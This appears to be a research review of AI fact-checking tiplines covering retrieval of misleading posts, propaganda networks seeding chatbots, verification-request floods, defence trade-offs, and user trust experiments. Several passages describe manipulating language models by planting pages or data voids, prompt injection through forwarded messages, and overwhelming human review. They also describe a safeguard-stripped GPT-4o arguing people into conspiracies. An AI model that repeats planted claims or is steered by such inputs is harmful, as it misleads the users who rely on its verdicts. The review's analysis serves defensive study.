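| Model | From memory | With one retrieved post | With five | With only misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 70% | 69% | 36% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 65% | 66% | 46% |
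| o4-mini | 64% | 63% | 63% | 33% |

All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than without them. The software retrieved a misleading post for 21% of claims when it retrieved one post per claim, and for 45% when it retrieved five.

The losses in the last column look worse than they are. The researchers chose those posts because they had fooled an LLM, and only 788 of the claims had any such posts, so these claims may be harder than the rest. GPT-4o lost the least, even though it is the closest relative of the model that did the labelling. The archive also held only Reddit posts, whereas a real search returns official pages and news reports too. The quarterly tests of early 2026 showed that newer models do gain from that kind of search.

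C. Zeng and colleagues found that models often failed to notice when a claim and a document referred to different periods, a familiar error in fact-checking. In a small comparison with 64 items, two people who knew little about politics did better after reading the posts, while the LLMs did worse.

Unlike the Reddit users, some propagandists may be trying to mislead chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the "Pravda network", a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard suggested that the network was flooding the web to get its claims into AI systems.

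Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate than NewsGuard did. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly, and 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a Kremlin claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for including answers that flagged a claim as disinformation in its count. They attribute chatbots' support for Kremlin claims mainly to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have barely covered, so that a search finds little except propaganda.

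Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, ran a much larger test, putting 6,000 questions to five models and collecting nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions based on Kremlin propaganda agreed with it, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

The averages are reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot about the war in general, but less so for a tipline. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers cited the Pravda network, almost all in response to narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. People forward messages about this kind of detail to tiplines. For example, a rumour about one polling booth is a data void in its first hours, even if nobody has planted anything.

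NewsGuard's later audits also found higher rates, partly because NewsGuard chooses claims that are already spreading. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers with false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), which reproduces NewsGuard's summary. If all the remaining answers were correct debunks, the share of correct debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%.

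By January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The round used only ten claims, so the change may be due as much to the claims as to the models.

Chatbots' error rates can also differ by language. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports NewsGuard's test of 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. When questions were phrased as ordinary users might ask them, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Meta AI, the assistant inside WhatsApp, repeated them 10% of the time in English and 25% in Mandarin. Each chatbot answered only 20 such questions per language, so Meta AI gave two wrong answers in English and five in Mandarin.

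The comparison across topics is probably more reliable because it pools all the chatbots. They repeated falsehoods about Taiwan 35% of the time and falsehoods aimed at the West 20% of the time. One false claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's assistant found no credible evidence for the petition when asked in English, but confirmed it when asked in Mandarin, citing Xinhua, China's state news agency. Lin and Blachez think Chinese state media dominate the sources because foreign media report little of Taiwan's local news.

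In the English-language test by NPR and NewsGuard, the chatbots debunked the planted stories about three-quarters of the time. In one failure, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and it attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The warning that no official source confirmed the claim came in the sixth paragraph, and someone reading on a phone in a busy family group may well stop before then.

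Operators who want a cheap model may consider a Chinese one. NewsGuard found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*). The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which is a less serious failure on a tipline than confirming a false claim.

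### What an archive avoids and what it gives up

An archive-based bot does not search the open web, so planted pages can't reach it through search. But the forwarded message still goes to an LLM, so prompt injection remains possible. The LLM's output is also shaped by its training data. A May 2026 study in *Nature*, cited by Lin and Blachez, found that almost a quarter of the content on Chinese political leaders and institutions in a widely used training dataset substantially overlapped with the wording of state-coordinated media.

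The archive's safety depends on the rules for adding to it. A newsroom's archive is hard to corrupt from outside. Anyone can add a reply to Cofacts, and an expert interviewed by the Taiwan FactCheck Center compared it to Wikipedia, with no guarantee that a given reply is right. Dubawa's bot can repeat a mistake made by one of its approved news outlets.

The bot gives up coverage for this protection, and the Checkpoint figure of 12 fact-checked claims out of 119 allows a rough estimate of the loss. If one person asked about each of the 119 claims, and all of them were false, an archive-based bot with all 12 fact-checks would give 12 right answers and leave 107 people without an answer. An open-web assistant that repeated falsehoods at NewsGuard's English rate of 24% would give about 90 right answers and 29 wrong ones. At 10%, the upper limit in Greene and Shapiro's study, it would give about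 107 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, the two services come out equal when

90 − 29k = 12, or k ≈ 2.7, at the 24% rate

107 − 12k = 12, or k ≈ 7.9, at the 10% rate

On these rough figures, the archive-based bot is the better choice only if a wrong verdict does at least three to eight times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong verdict about a home remedy that does nothing probably isn't that harmful, but one about a false voting rule on election day easily could be. An attacker who planted that rule would also have pushed the error rate up.

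### Misuse on record

*Operation Overload*, a report by the Finnish company CheckFirst, describes the best-documented flood of verification requests, in which a pro-Russian campaign used email and social media to urge more than 800 organisations, many of them newsrooms, to check fabricated graffiti, videos and screenshots. CheckFirst believes the campaign aimed to waste journalists' time and to get the false stories published as debunks. The second aim seems to have succeeded, since more than 250 fact-checks had mentioned the stories, according to a news report on Nordot. A debunk of a story that nobody had heard also goes into an archive, and a bot may later offer it to users.

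CheckFirst has since counted more than 700 further emails and nearly 600 fabricated items from September 2024 onwards, but fact-checkers learned to recognise them. *Operation Overload in SEE*, by the Southeast European fact-checking network SEE Check, reports that the campaign continues in the region but has much less effect. These accounts describe emails and social media mentions, and none records a similar campaign against a messaging-app tipline.

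Tiplines receive ordinary spam. Some messages sent to Checkpoint in India were spam, and in late 2021 Cofacts acted against several users who had posted advertising or spam.

A chain message that spread in Taiwan from June 2021 told people to remove five "fake friends" from LINE, including Cofacts and the fact-checker MyGoPen, claiming they were spying on group chats. By April 2022 the list had grown to seven and included the Taiwan FactCheck Center, which had rated the message false in *【錯誤】網傳「請檢查組員中有沒有下列七個假好友...」* (2021).

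The rumour was partly true. Three of the accounts, including Cofacts, could join group chats, and an engineer told the Center that a bot inside a group can technically see the group's messages. MyGoPen's account couldn't join groups. A Cofacts organiser said that its bot only compares messages with its database and keeps no record of them, and pointed to the project's public code as proof.

There seem to be no reports in English or Chinese of anyone copying a named fact-checking bot, although there may be some in Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish. The nearest example is War on Fakes, a Russian website and Telegram channel that launched the day before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* says that War on Fakes copies the look and language of Western fact-checkers and spreads propaganda.

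Fake accounts of other kinds are common on LINE. MyGoPen's *【詐騙】掃QR Code加入領超商禮券2000元?* warns about one that offered shopping vouchers in the name of 7-Eleven, and that such an account can later change its name and picture to pose as someone else. LINE puts a coloured shield on accounts it has reviewed, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has tested a verification scheme with LINE for government accounts.

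An LLM may not be much help in telling a real account from a fake one. Cofacts' *這個是MyGoPen麥擱騙 真人客服傳的!(big smile)* is the entry for a message that claimed to come from MyGoPen's human staff. No volunteer had replied yet, and the automatic comment suggested that "MyGoPen" might be a pun or a spoof and not a real organisation. Caution was reasonable, since anyone could have sent the message, but MyGoPen is a real fact-checker certified by the IFCN.

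### What the defences cost

Limiting a bot to a single turn, which helped protect CheckMate, also makes it less useful because users can't ask follow-up questions. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when the user asks them to look at the evidence again.

Advai warns that too much public information about a system's internal structure makes attacks easier, and CheckMate's code is online. But Cofacts could answer the spying rumour partly because its code was public. A service that asks strangers to trust its verdicts probably has to accept some of the security risk of being open.

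Human review is the most valuable defence against a false certification, but also the easiest to overwhelm. According to a text on Cofacts, MyGoPen's bot passes a user to a person only if it finds nothing in its archive. Claim matching also helps against simple floods, since a thousand copies of one message need only one verdict, but it does little against a thousand different messages. If volunteers can assess 100 tips a day and pick them at random, 50 real tips that arrive among 1,000 fake ones each have a chance of about 10% of reaching a person that day. An operator who responds by letting the LLM decide on its own removes human review, as the attacker wanted.

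## Experiments on belief, sharing and trust

A correct verdict helps people, and a false one harms them, only if they believe it. Researchers test how people respond by showing them claims with verdicts attached, then asking which claims they believe and which they would share.

### A mock bot with half its labels wrong

Lim (2024), in *Fact Checking Chatbot*, showed 527 people in Singapore a set of 16 screenshots of a WhatsApp chat with an invented account called "SG News Fact Checker". Each screenshot contained a headline and a label, "TRUE" or "FALSE". Eight headlines were true and eight were false, and most were about COVID-19 or government policy. Half of the labels were deliberately wrong. The chat credited the verdict to Gov.sg (the government's main public information site), to the newspaper *The Straits Times*, to an "Artificial Intelligence fact checking system", or to nobody. The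 researchers chose all the labels, so only the credited source differed. Participants rated each headline on a four-point scale from "Definitely False" to "Definitely True".

Adherence is how often a person's judgement matches the label, whether the label is right or wrong. Someone who ignored the labels would still match them about half the time, because half of the true headlines and half of the false ones were mislabelled. Only adherence above 0.5 could therefore be due to the labels.

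| Source named in the chat | Stated trust, out of 7 | Adherence | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 5.45 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| *The Straits Times* | 5.01 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| AI system | 4.51 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Nobody | not asked | 0.61 | 0.11 |

People said they trusted the government most and AI least, but then followed the AI labels most and the government's least. Compared with an unsigned verdict, the newspaper's name made no difference, and the government's name made people slightly less likely to follow the label. The differences between AI and the other three are too large to be chance, but they are small. The named source explained less than 1% of the variation in how much people followed the labels.

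Lim suggests that people saw the government as biased because it was judging stories about itself, while a computer seemed neutral. The wrong labels are another possible explanation. Several of the false headlines embarrassed the government, such as one about police officers taunting an elderly woman, so some participants probably saw Gov.sg confirm a story that it would never confirm. People who trusted the government and knew its position had good reason to reject that label. The paper compares averages across sources, so its statistics can't show whether the people who trusted the government most followed it least.

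### What a wrong verdict costs

On a scale from 1 (confidently wrong) to 4 (confidently right), participants averaged 3.02 when an AI label was correct and 2.33 when it was wrong. The second score is below the 2.5 midpoint, so the average participant leaned towards the wrong answer. Based on Lim's overall averages, the other three conditions combined averaged about 2.89 with a correct label and 2.48 with a wrong one.

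Because people follow the AI more, its name helps when the bot is right and hurts when it is wrong. If the bot is right with probability q, the expected accuracy of its users is

with the AI's name: 3.02q + 2.33(1 − q)

with another name or none: 2.89q + 2.48(1 − q)

The two are equal when q is about 0.53. Above that, the AI's name improves users' beliefs on average, and most bots in the recent accuracy tests would exceed this threshold. But someone who forwards a real notice about the voter list and gets "False" is worse off under the AI's name, even if a thousand other users are better off.

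Participants followed only 71% of the correct labels, and they followed 53% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for a bot that is right nine times in ten, its users would judge 0.9 × 71% + 0.1 × 47% ≈ 69% of headlines correctly, while someone who always followed the bot would get 90%. The rates probably would not hold, though, because some participants may have noticed that this bot was often wrong, and people rely more on accurate bots.

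Lim had no group that saw headlines without any label, so the experiment can't show whether people were better or worse off with the bot than without it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment that had a control group and used 40 real political headlines, half of them true. It found that an LLM's fact-checks can leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones, so a verdict that makes people doubt everything does not improve it.

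Conversations can mislead people, as labels can. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version with its safeguards removed was as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. A fact-checking bot that relies on an inaccurate web page could therefore persuade users of something false.

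### Why stated trust misleads designers

In Lim's experiment, the government's name produced the lowest adherence, although a survey of Singaporeans would have suggested it was the best name to put on a bot. Because people rated AI lowest, an operator might also assume they would treat its verdicts with caution and leave out a warning about errors. This would fail the users who most needed the warning, those who followed the labels while saying they did not much trust them.

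The mismatch also appears outside Singapore. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an American study of more than 14,000 people, led by the marketing scholar Cameron Martel. Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing of them by about 25%. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the labels still cut sharing by more than 16%. Survey questions about trust measure a general attitude, while a label appears next to a specific claim that the reader may know nothing about.

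High adherence is good only to the extent that the verdicts are right, so an operator would do better to measure the gap between how often users follow correct verdicts and how often they follow wrong ones. In Lim's data that gap was 18 points.

### Naming the model

Renault and colleagues tested whether 1,592 Americans responded differently to AI fact-checks when they knew which assistant had written them. Fact-checks by LLMs made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity.

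DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, kept the model the same and varied what participants were told about it. Each of the 2,144 American participants had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. The conversation persuaded participants less if they had first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. A politician may therefore be able to weaken a bot's corrections just by calling it partisan, whether or not the charge is fair.

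USAPP (2025), an LSE politics blog, reported on another American experiment, which randomised the features of social media posts and measured how people engaged with them. Fact-checks credited to AI worked especially well on Republicans. Together with the Singapore result, this suggests that an unbranded AI benefits from seeming neutral, and that it can lose this advantage once people connect it with one side. All three brand and bias experiments took place in the United States, where party loyalty is strong, and none tested Meta AI, the name WhatsApp users see. The result may also apply to bots with an official owner, such as Malaysia's AIFA, when the rumour is about that owner.

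### A chatbot, an explanation and a list of links

Lim's participants read a one-word verdict. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) compared richer forms of correction in the United States, India and Singapore between October 2024 and February 2025. They used genuine photographs with false captions. One photograph showed trains in Singapore and came from a story about a fare increase, but its caption was about Indian cities getting metro lines.

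The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. A control group saw unrelated news, a second group got links to sources, and a third got a written explanation. The fourth talked to a "Socratic" chatbot, which taught by asking questions in five steps about the picture, the caption, the source and the surrounding evidence before it gave a verdict. The dialogue followed the logic of Sniffer, a detector that the same team had built for such images, but a general-purpose model from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the replies.

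More than 4,000 people took part. The figure of about 2,200 in the paper's summary covers only the chatbot and control groups. The counts are not entirely consistent, since the paper lists 384 Indians assigned to the chatbot but analyses 446.

Right after the correction, the chatbot group had the best discernment, with an advantage of d = 0.097 over control. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from each other. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbot group averaged 3.268 and the control group 3.206, and the standard deviation was about 0.64:

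d = (3.268 − 3.206) / 0.64 ≈ 0.097

If one person were picked at random from each group, the chatbot user would have the higher score about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the chatbot had no effect. A difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the chatbot did nothing (p = 0.023).

The written explanation scored 3.234 and the links 3.219, and neither was clearly better than control. The chatbot and the written explanation differed by only 0.034, and the paper does not test them directly against each other, so the results do not show that the chatbot worked better.

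The format of the correction made almost no difference to people's willingness to share the false items. On a scale from 1 to 5, the control group averaged 2.70 and the three corrected groups 2.54 to 2.56, a fall of d = 0.11 to 0.12 each. A list of links reduced willingness to share about as much as a five-step conversation, at far lower cost. The effect came from India and Singapore. In the United States, where fieldwork took place in the last weeks of the presidential campaign, none of the three formats clearly changed willingness to share.

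The gains in discernment are harder to interpret because the researchers describe the test items as six pieces of fake news in one place and as a mix of true and false in another. They scored each item for accuracy and averaged the scores, so if most items were false, a person who became suspicious of everything would also have scored higher.

### One week later

About half of the participants returned a week later and judged items without help. The question was whether they had learned how to check a picture, which the paper calls metalearning, or had only corrected their view of the items they had discussed. The researchers took each group's change over the week and subtracted the control group's change:

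(later score − first score) for the chatbot group − (later score − first score) for control

The result was −0.100 for the chatbot group (p = 0.09), +0.017 for the links group and −0.014 for the written explanation group. The last two were indistinguishable from zero. Jaidka and colleagues interpret this as a decline specific to the chatbot. They argue that fluent dialogue leads users to trust the chatbot as they would a conversation partner, so they accept its verdict without practising the steps that led to it.

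Ordinary forgetting would produce similar numbers. The chatbot group started the week ahead of the control group, so if it lost that advantage, its change over the week would be negative relative to control.

| Group | Gain over control at first | Expected change if the gain vanished | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.013 | −0.013 | +0.017 |
| Written explanation | +0.028 | −0.028 | −0.014 |
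| Chatbot | +0.062 | −0.062 | −0.100 |

Each measured change has a margin of error of about 0.12, and all three are well within that margin of the values in the forgetting column. The comparison is approximate because the first column covers everyone and the last covers only those who came back. Still, the pooled figures are much more consistent with the benefit disappearing than with the chatbot leaving people worse off than if they had never used it.

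Separate results for India and Singapore suggest that forgetting does not fully explain the decline. When the researchers measured the Indian participants' change from their last false item in the first session, instead of from their average, the chatbot group fell by 0.528 relative to control (p = 0.0008). This is unlikely to be chance, even though the paper reports more than a dozen such comparisons. But the links and explanation groups fell by 0.239 and 0.258 on the same measure, so perhaps half of the drop was unrelated to conversation. The Indian participants also declined on items the chatbot had never discussed, which supports the paper's explanation.

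In Singapore, the decline was concentrated in items that people saw a second time, and the comparison was between 51 chatbot users and 62 controls. Repetition may be a cause, because people tend to rate a claim as truer when they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect). A chatbot that quotes the false caption during a five-step dialogue exposes users to it more often than a list of links does. In one of the published conversations, the bot repeats the whole caption twice.

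American participants who had received any of the three corrections did better on repeated items, by 0.45 to 0.58 relative to control. A natural reading is that they remembered the correction of each particular picture for a week. Jaidka and colleagues instead attribute the gain to a general benefit of seeing an item twice, but the control group also saw some items twice, so subtracting its change should have removed any such benefit. If people did remember the corrections, this is the most encouraging result in the study for a tipline, whose users want an answer about one message.

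The items varied a great deal. The control group, which received no correction, improved by about 0.14 in India and 0.32 in Singapore over the week, mostly because the second session used different items. Both shifts are larger than the chatbot's pooled decline. There was also no statistical evidence that the effects differed between countries (p = 0.77), so the ranking of India and Singapore ahead of the United States is provisional.

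The effects of corrections made without AI also fade, at different speeds. Jaidka and colleagues cite fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom that still had a detectable effect on beliefs after two weeks, and COVID-19 fact-checks in three richer countries whose effect disappeared within weeks. They also cite an hour-long media literacy class in India that did not measurably improve people's ability to spot misinformation. A few minutes with a chatbot was unlikely to improve it either.

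### Feeling informed and depending on the bot

Two earlier studies led Jaidka and colleagues to expect a shallow effect. The first, Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, gave people in the United States and India news about political parties' policies, either as a list or through a chatbot. Its main analysis covers 894 people. According to the abstract, those who got their news from GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, particularly in the chatbot format.

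In the supplementary tables, both chatbots, one using articles found by GPT-4o and the other using articles from Google News, raised people's confidence by a little under a fifth of a standard deviation and their knowledge scores by more. A static list of GPT-4o's articles raised neither. Discernment was lower than in the remaining group by 0.191 for the GPT-4o chatbot, 0.145 for the static GPT-4o list and 0.064 for the Google News chatbot, but only the first difference was statistically significant. The articles people read seem to have mattered more than the conversation for whether they could spot a falsehood.

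One table also calls the outcome "susceptibility" to misinformation while another calls it "discernment", which would reverse the meaning of every number. Discernment is probably the right label, since people with higher cognitive ability scored higher on it. But if so, the losses were concentrated among men, which contradicts the abstract's report of greater declines among everyone else. Until this is resolved, the study is weak evidence that chatbots harm discernment and better evidence that they raise confidence. About 95% of its Indian participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, so they were also far from typical WhatsApp users.

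The second study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), followed the same people for a month. It recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether captioned news pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone.

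Participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help. When they started out wrong, they changed their answer in 81% of conversations. But when they judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. They got worse at recognising fakes, while their accuracy on real news held steady. The share of their messages that agreed with the chatbot also rose, from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% by the end.

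Rani and colleagues describe this as dependence, which fits the rising agreement. But accuracy at the start of each session, before participants used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, and that fall could be chance (p = 0.127). If people had lost a skill, they should have lacked it then too. The drop appeared only at the end of a session that lasted about 40 minutes, so it could also have come from participants being tired and wanting to finish. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that such a group would help separate reliance from other causes.

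The chatbot in this study was also unusually reliable because the researchers had removed six of their 55 news items after it misjudged them. Participants who learned to agree with it were mostly making a sensible choice, and the study can't show how much harm that habit would do when the chatbot is wrong.

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, had better controls. They divided 961 people into four groups. Two groups used an AI fact-checking system, one in a version that gave a verdict with evidence and the other in a version that helped users explore the evidence and decide for themselves. A third group searched on its own with only some guidance on procedure, and a fourth read unrelated news. The two AI groups had by far the largest immediate gains, around d = 1.0 compared with the news readers, ten times the three-country effect. Ten days later, on new claims, they did no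 better than the news readers, while the people who had searched for themselves kept a large advantage.

This is the best support for the idea that people learn to check claims by checking them. However, the researchers randomised the two AI groups and the news readers together and added the self-search group in a second phase, so its members may have differed from the others from the start. Earlier research that Churina and colleagues cite also found that asking people to search online can increase their belief in false claims, so telling users to search is not a safe substitute for giving them an answer.

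Withholding the verdict did not help people learn in this study. The effect of Althea faded whether it supplied the verdict or left it to the user. This gives no reason to expect hints like those from Cofacts to teach users to manage without the bot.

### From a survey to a family group

The people in these experiments did not choose the claims they judged. Tipline users ask about a message they already doubt, so they may read the answer more closely, or may only want confirmation. In the three-country study, at least 98% of people assigned to the chatbot exchanged messages with it, because it was part of a survey they were paid to take. WhatsApp users can stop at the first question. Some participants who continued were barely engaged. When the bot asked one Indian participant why the picture of Singapore's trains matched the caption, the participant answered "Yeah right".

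The experiments also measured what people said they would share. A fall of 0.16 on a five-point willingness scale cannot be converted into a number of messages not forwarded, and a person who declines to share a picture in a survey may still send it to a relative. Small effects can add up when millions of people see a correction, but tiplines reach far fewer people. Field trials, such as one in South Africa, are better for measuring what people do outside a survey.

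Most participants judged neatly presented items in English or another major language, mainly online and through survey panels. Lim's sample had too few older people because the survey was in English and online, yet older relatives are among the people operators most want to reach.

The AI systems date mostly from 2024, and some participants in the three-country study complained that the chatbot was slow or repeated itself. A better chatbot would probably persuade more people at first, but it is less clear whether its effect would last longer. It could also make wrong verdicts more convincing. The three studies that measured fading all used chatbots that were nearly always right. Only Lim deliberately gave people wrong labels, and that study involved no conversation. No experiment here had people talk for a month to a bot that is wrong one time in ten, which is closer to what a tipline with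 an LLM would offer.

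## Field trials, surveys and interviews

Outside surveys, many people never open the corrections they receive, which arrive among messages from relatives. Field trials in Africa and India have tested the effects of fact-checks and lessons in everyday life, but none of these trials used an LLM.

### Six months of fact-checks in South Africa

Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy and three colleagues ran the longest of these trials with Africa Check. They described it in *Mercury Project Spotlight*, an interview with EGAP, a network of governance researchers. Between October 2020 and September 2021 they recruited 8,947 adults through Facebook advertisements. Participants had to use WhatsApp and understand English. Their average age was 28, and 76% lived in urban areas.

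Africa Check sent treated participants three fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, about 39 in all. Most of them debunked false stories about politics, health or social issues that were spreading in South Africa. A control group received none. *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, describes four formats. One was a text message with a one-sentence finding on each claim and a link to the full article. The other three were podcasts: a lively conversation of six to eight minutes, a shorter cut of it, and an "empathetic" version in which the hosts acknowledged that fear for family and friends can lead people to believe a hoax.

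To encourage attention, the researchers also offered optional monthly quizzes and paid participants more if they got most answers right. For 83% of the treated participants, chosen at random, the quizzes covered recent fact-checks. The other treated participants and the control group got questions about popular culture. The table compares the treated participants who had fact-check quizzes with the control group, with all formats pooled.

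| Outcome after six months | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Answers about Africa Check's recent fact-checks | +0.41 |
| Telling new true stories from new false ones | +0.06 |
| Doubting well-known conspiracy theories | +0.11 |
| Knowing how to verify news | +0.10 |
| Trust in social media other than WhatsApp | −0.08 |
| Getting news from social media | no clear change |
| How often they tried to verify claims | no clear change |
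| Favourable views of the government | +0.06 |

Recipients' chance of correctly answering a question about a recent Africa Check fact-check rose from 40% to 50%. The fact-checks had a much smaller effect on discernment, the ability to tell true stories from false ones, which was tested with two true and two false stories that Africa Check had not covered. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, which means a random recipient would outscore a random member of the control group about 52 times in 100. Recipients became more doubtful of the false stories, but their belief in the true ones did not clearly change, so the fact-checks did not simply make them suspicious of everything.

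Participants whose quizzes covered popular culture showed little improvement in discernment, although Africa Check had sent them the same material. A real service does not pay its users to read, so this result is the better guide to what one would achieve. The payments did create some lasting interest. At the end, about 89% of treated participants quizzed on the fact-checks asked to receive Africa Check's podcast, compared with 75% of the control group.

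J-PAL reports gains in discernment of 0.12 for the text messages, the shortest format, and 0.14 for the empathetic podcast, with no significant gain for the other two podcasts. Recipients clicked only about 11% of the links in the texts, but the texts themselves included the finding. The researchers told EGAP that busy people probably read only what fits into a short break, while people who like podcasts keep listening only if the hosts show empathy. The text group had only about 780 people, half as many as each podcast group, so its result is less certain.

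These two formats also reduced how often people said they shared stories from social media, by 0.11 standard deviations, or 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Only the text messages changed answers about COVID-19. Recipients said they were more willing to get vaccinated, wear a mask and cut back on indoor activities, with a combined effect of 0.16 standard deviations.

Participants did not verify more often overall, but they turned to Africa Check more and to traditional media less. If a bot replaces other checks in the same way, its errors will matter more because fewer users will discover them elsewhere.

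The shift towards the government included more trust in official information and a greater intention to vote for the region's governing party. Many of the rumours had accused politicians of corruption or incompetence, so correcting those rumours would tend to improve people's opinions of them. Africa Check is independent, which makes this result easier to accept. If a government-run bot such as Malaysia's AIFA had the same effect, it would be impossible to tell from a survey whether users had become better informed or had only accepted the government's version of events.

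About half of the 8,947 people completed the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, but those who stayed were probably more interested than those who left. Most outcomes, including sharing, were self-reported. The final survey took place at the end of the six months, so it can't show how long the effects lasted.

### What carries over to a bot

Africa Check chose the claims and sent the findings, whereas users of a bot choose what to ask. Someone who forwards a doubtful message already wants the answer and probably doesn't need to be paid to read it. In that respect, the trial may understate the effect of each tipline reply.

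The trial may greatly overstate how much a tipline improves people's general judgement. The small gain in judging new stories came after about 39 fact-checks, whereas more than half of the people who used the Brazilian tiplines in 2022 sent only one message. Africa Check's findings also came from professional fact-checkers. The trial did not test what people would learn from six months of messages if one in ten were wrong, but since participants remembered the correct findings, they would probably remember some of the wrong ones too.

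The result applies most directly to a bot that also sends fact-checks that users didn't request. Stating the finding in one sentence would be enough, and an operator could choose topics from the tips it receives.

### Two messages in Zimbabwe

The South African work grew out of a smaller trial, reported in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020). The researchers worked with Kubatana, a Zimbabwean civil society organisation with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers on 133 broadcast lists. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Kubatana sent one message about how fast the virus spreads and why distancing helps, and a week later sent another that debunked a fake cure. Both were in English, Shona and Ndebele.

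The researchers randomised when subscribers got each message, because withholding health information from half of them would have been hard to defend. Some lists got each week's message on Monday and the others on Saturday. On Thursday, when only the first group had received it, Kubatana sent everyone a short survey. Those who had received the message scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on factual questions, or about seven percentage points.

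The survey also measured whether people had broken the lockdown by visiting friends or family, which few would admit if asked directly. Half of the lists saw four harmless activities and the other half saw the same four plus the forbidden visit. People reported only how many they had done. The share who broke the rule is then

average count on the long list − average count on the short list

If the averages were, say, 2.37 and 2.00, the share would be 37%, and no individual would have had to admit to anything. The estimate was 37% among people who had not yet received the message and 7% among those who had, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

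A fall of 30 percentage points from a single WhatsApp message is hard to believe at face value. Only 868 people answered over the two weeks, roughly 217 in each of the four combinations of message and list. If the counts had a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error on the fall would be

1.96 × √(4 / 217) ≈ 0.27

The true fall could be anywhere from about 3 to 57 points. The response rate was 1–2%, and respondents had subscribed to a human rights organisation that they presumably trusted. Bowles and colleagues warn against applying the results to the general public. The effect on knowledge is more certain, but they measured it within days.

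Even this sympathetic audience showed signs of fatigue. Kubatana had increased its WhatsApp messages from one to three a week, and survey responses fell by half in the second week. Four people unsubscribed, which was unusual for the organisation.

### An hour's lesson in Bihar, and six hours

Fact-checkers would like people to learn to check claims themselves, so that they need a tipline less often. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested such training in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, during the 2019 general election. Trained staff visited people at home, spent about an hour teaching two ways to verify information, and left a leaflet with tips and corrections of four false political stories. A comparison group received a placebo. Two weeks later, staff returned to 1,224 people and asked them to judge 14 stories, 12 of them false.

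The lesson did not measurably increase the number of false stories that people recognised, perhaps partly because they already recognised 9.9 of the 12 on average. But the corrections themselves worked, at least briefly. Right after the lesson, fewer than 5% of people were wrong about either of two stories that the staff had just debunked.

The average also hid a political split. For false stories that favoured the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the lesson led non-supporters to identify 0.28 more stories as false and BJP supporters to identify 0.14 fewer, both small changes. Badrinathan thinks supporters were defending their party, and that non-supporters may also have answered as partisans when they called these stories false. Users may react the same way when a tipline corrects a political rumour.

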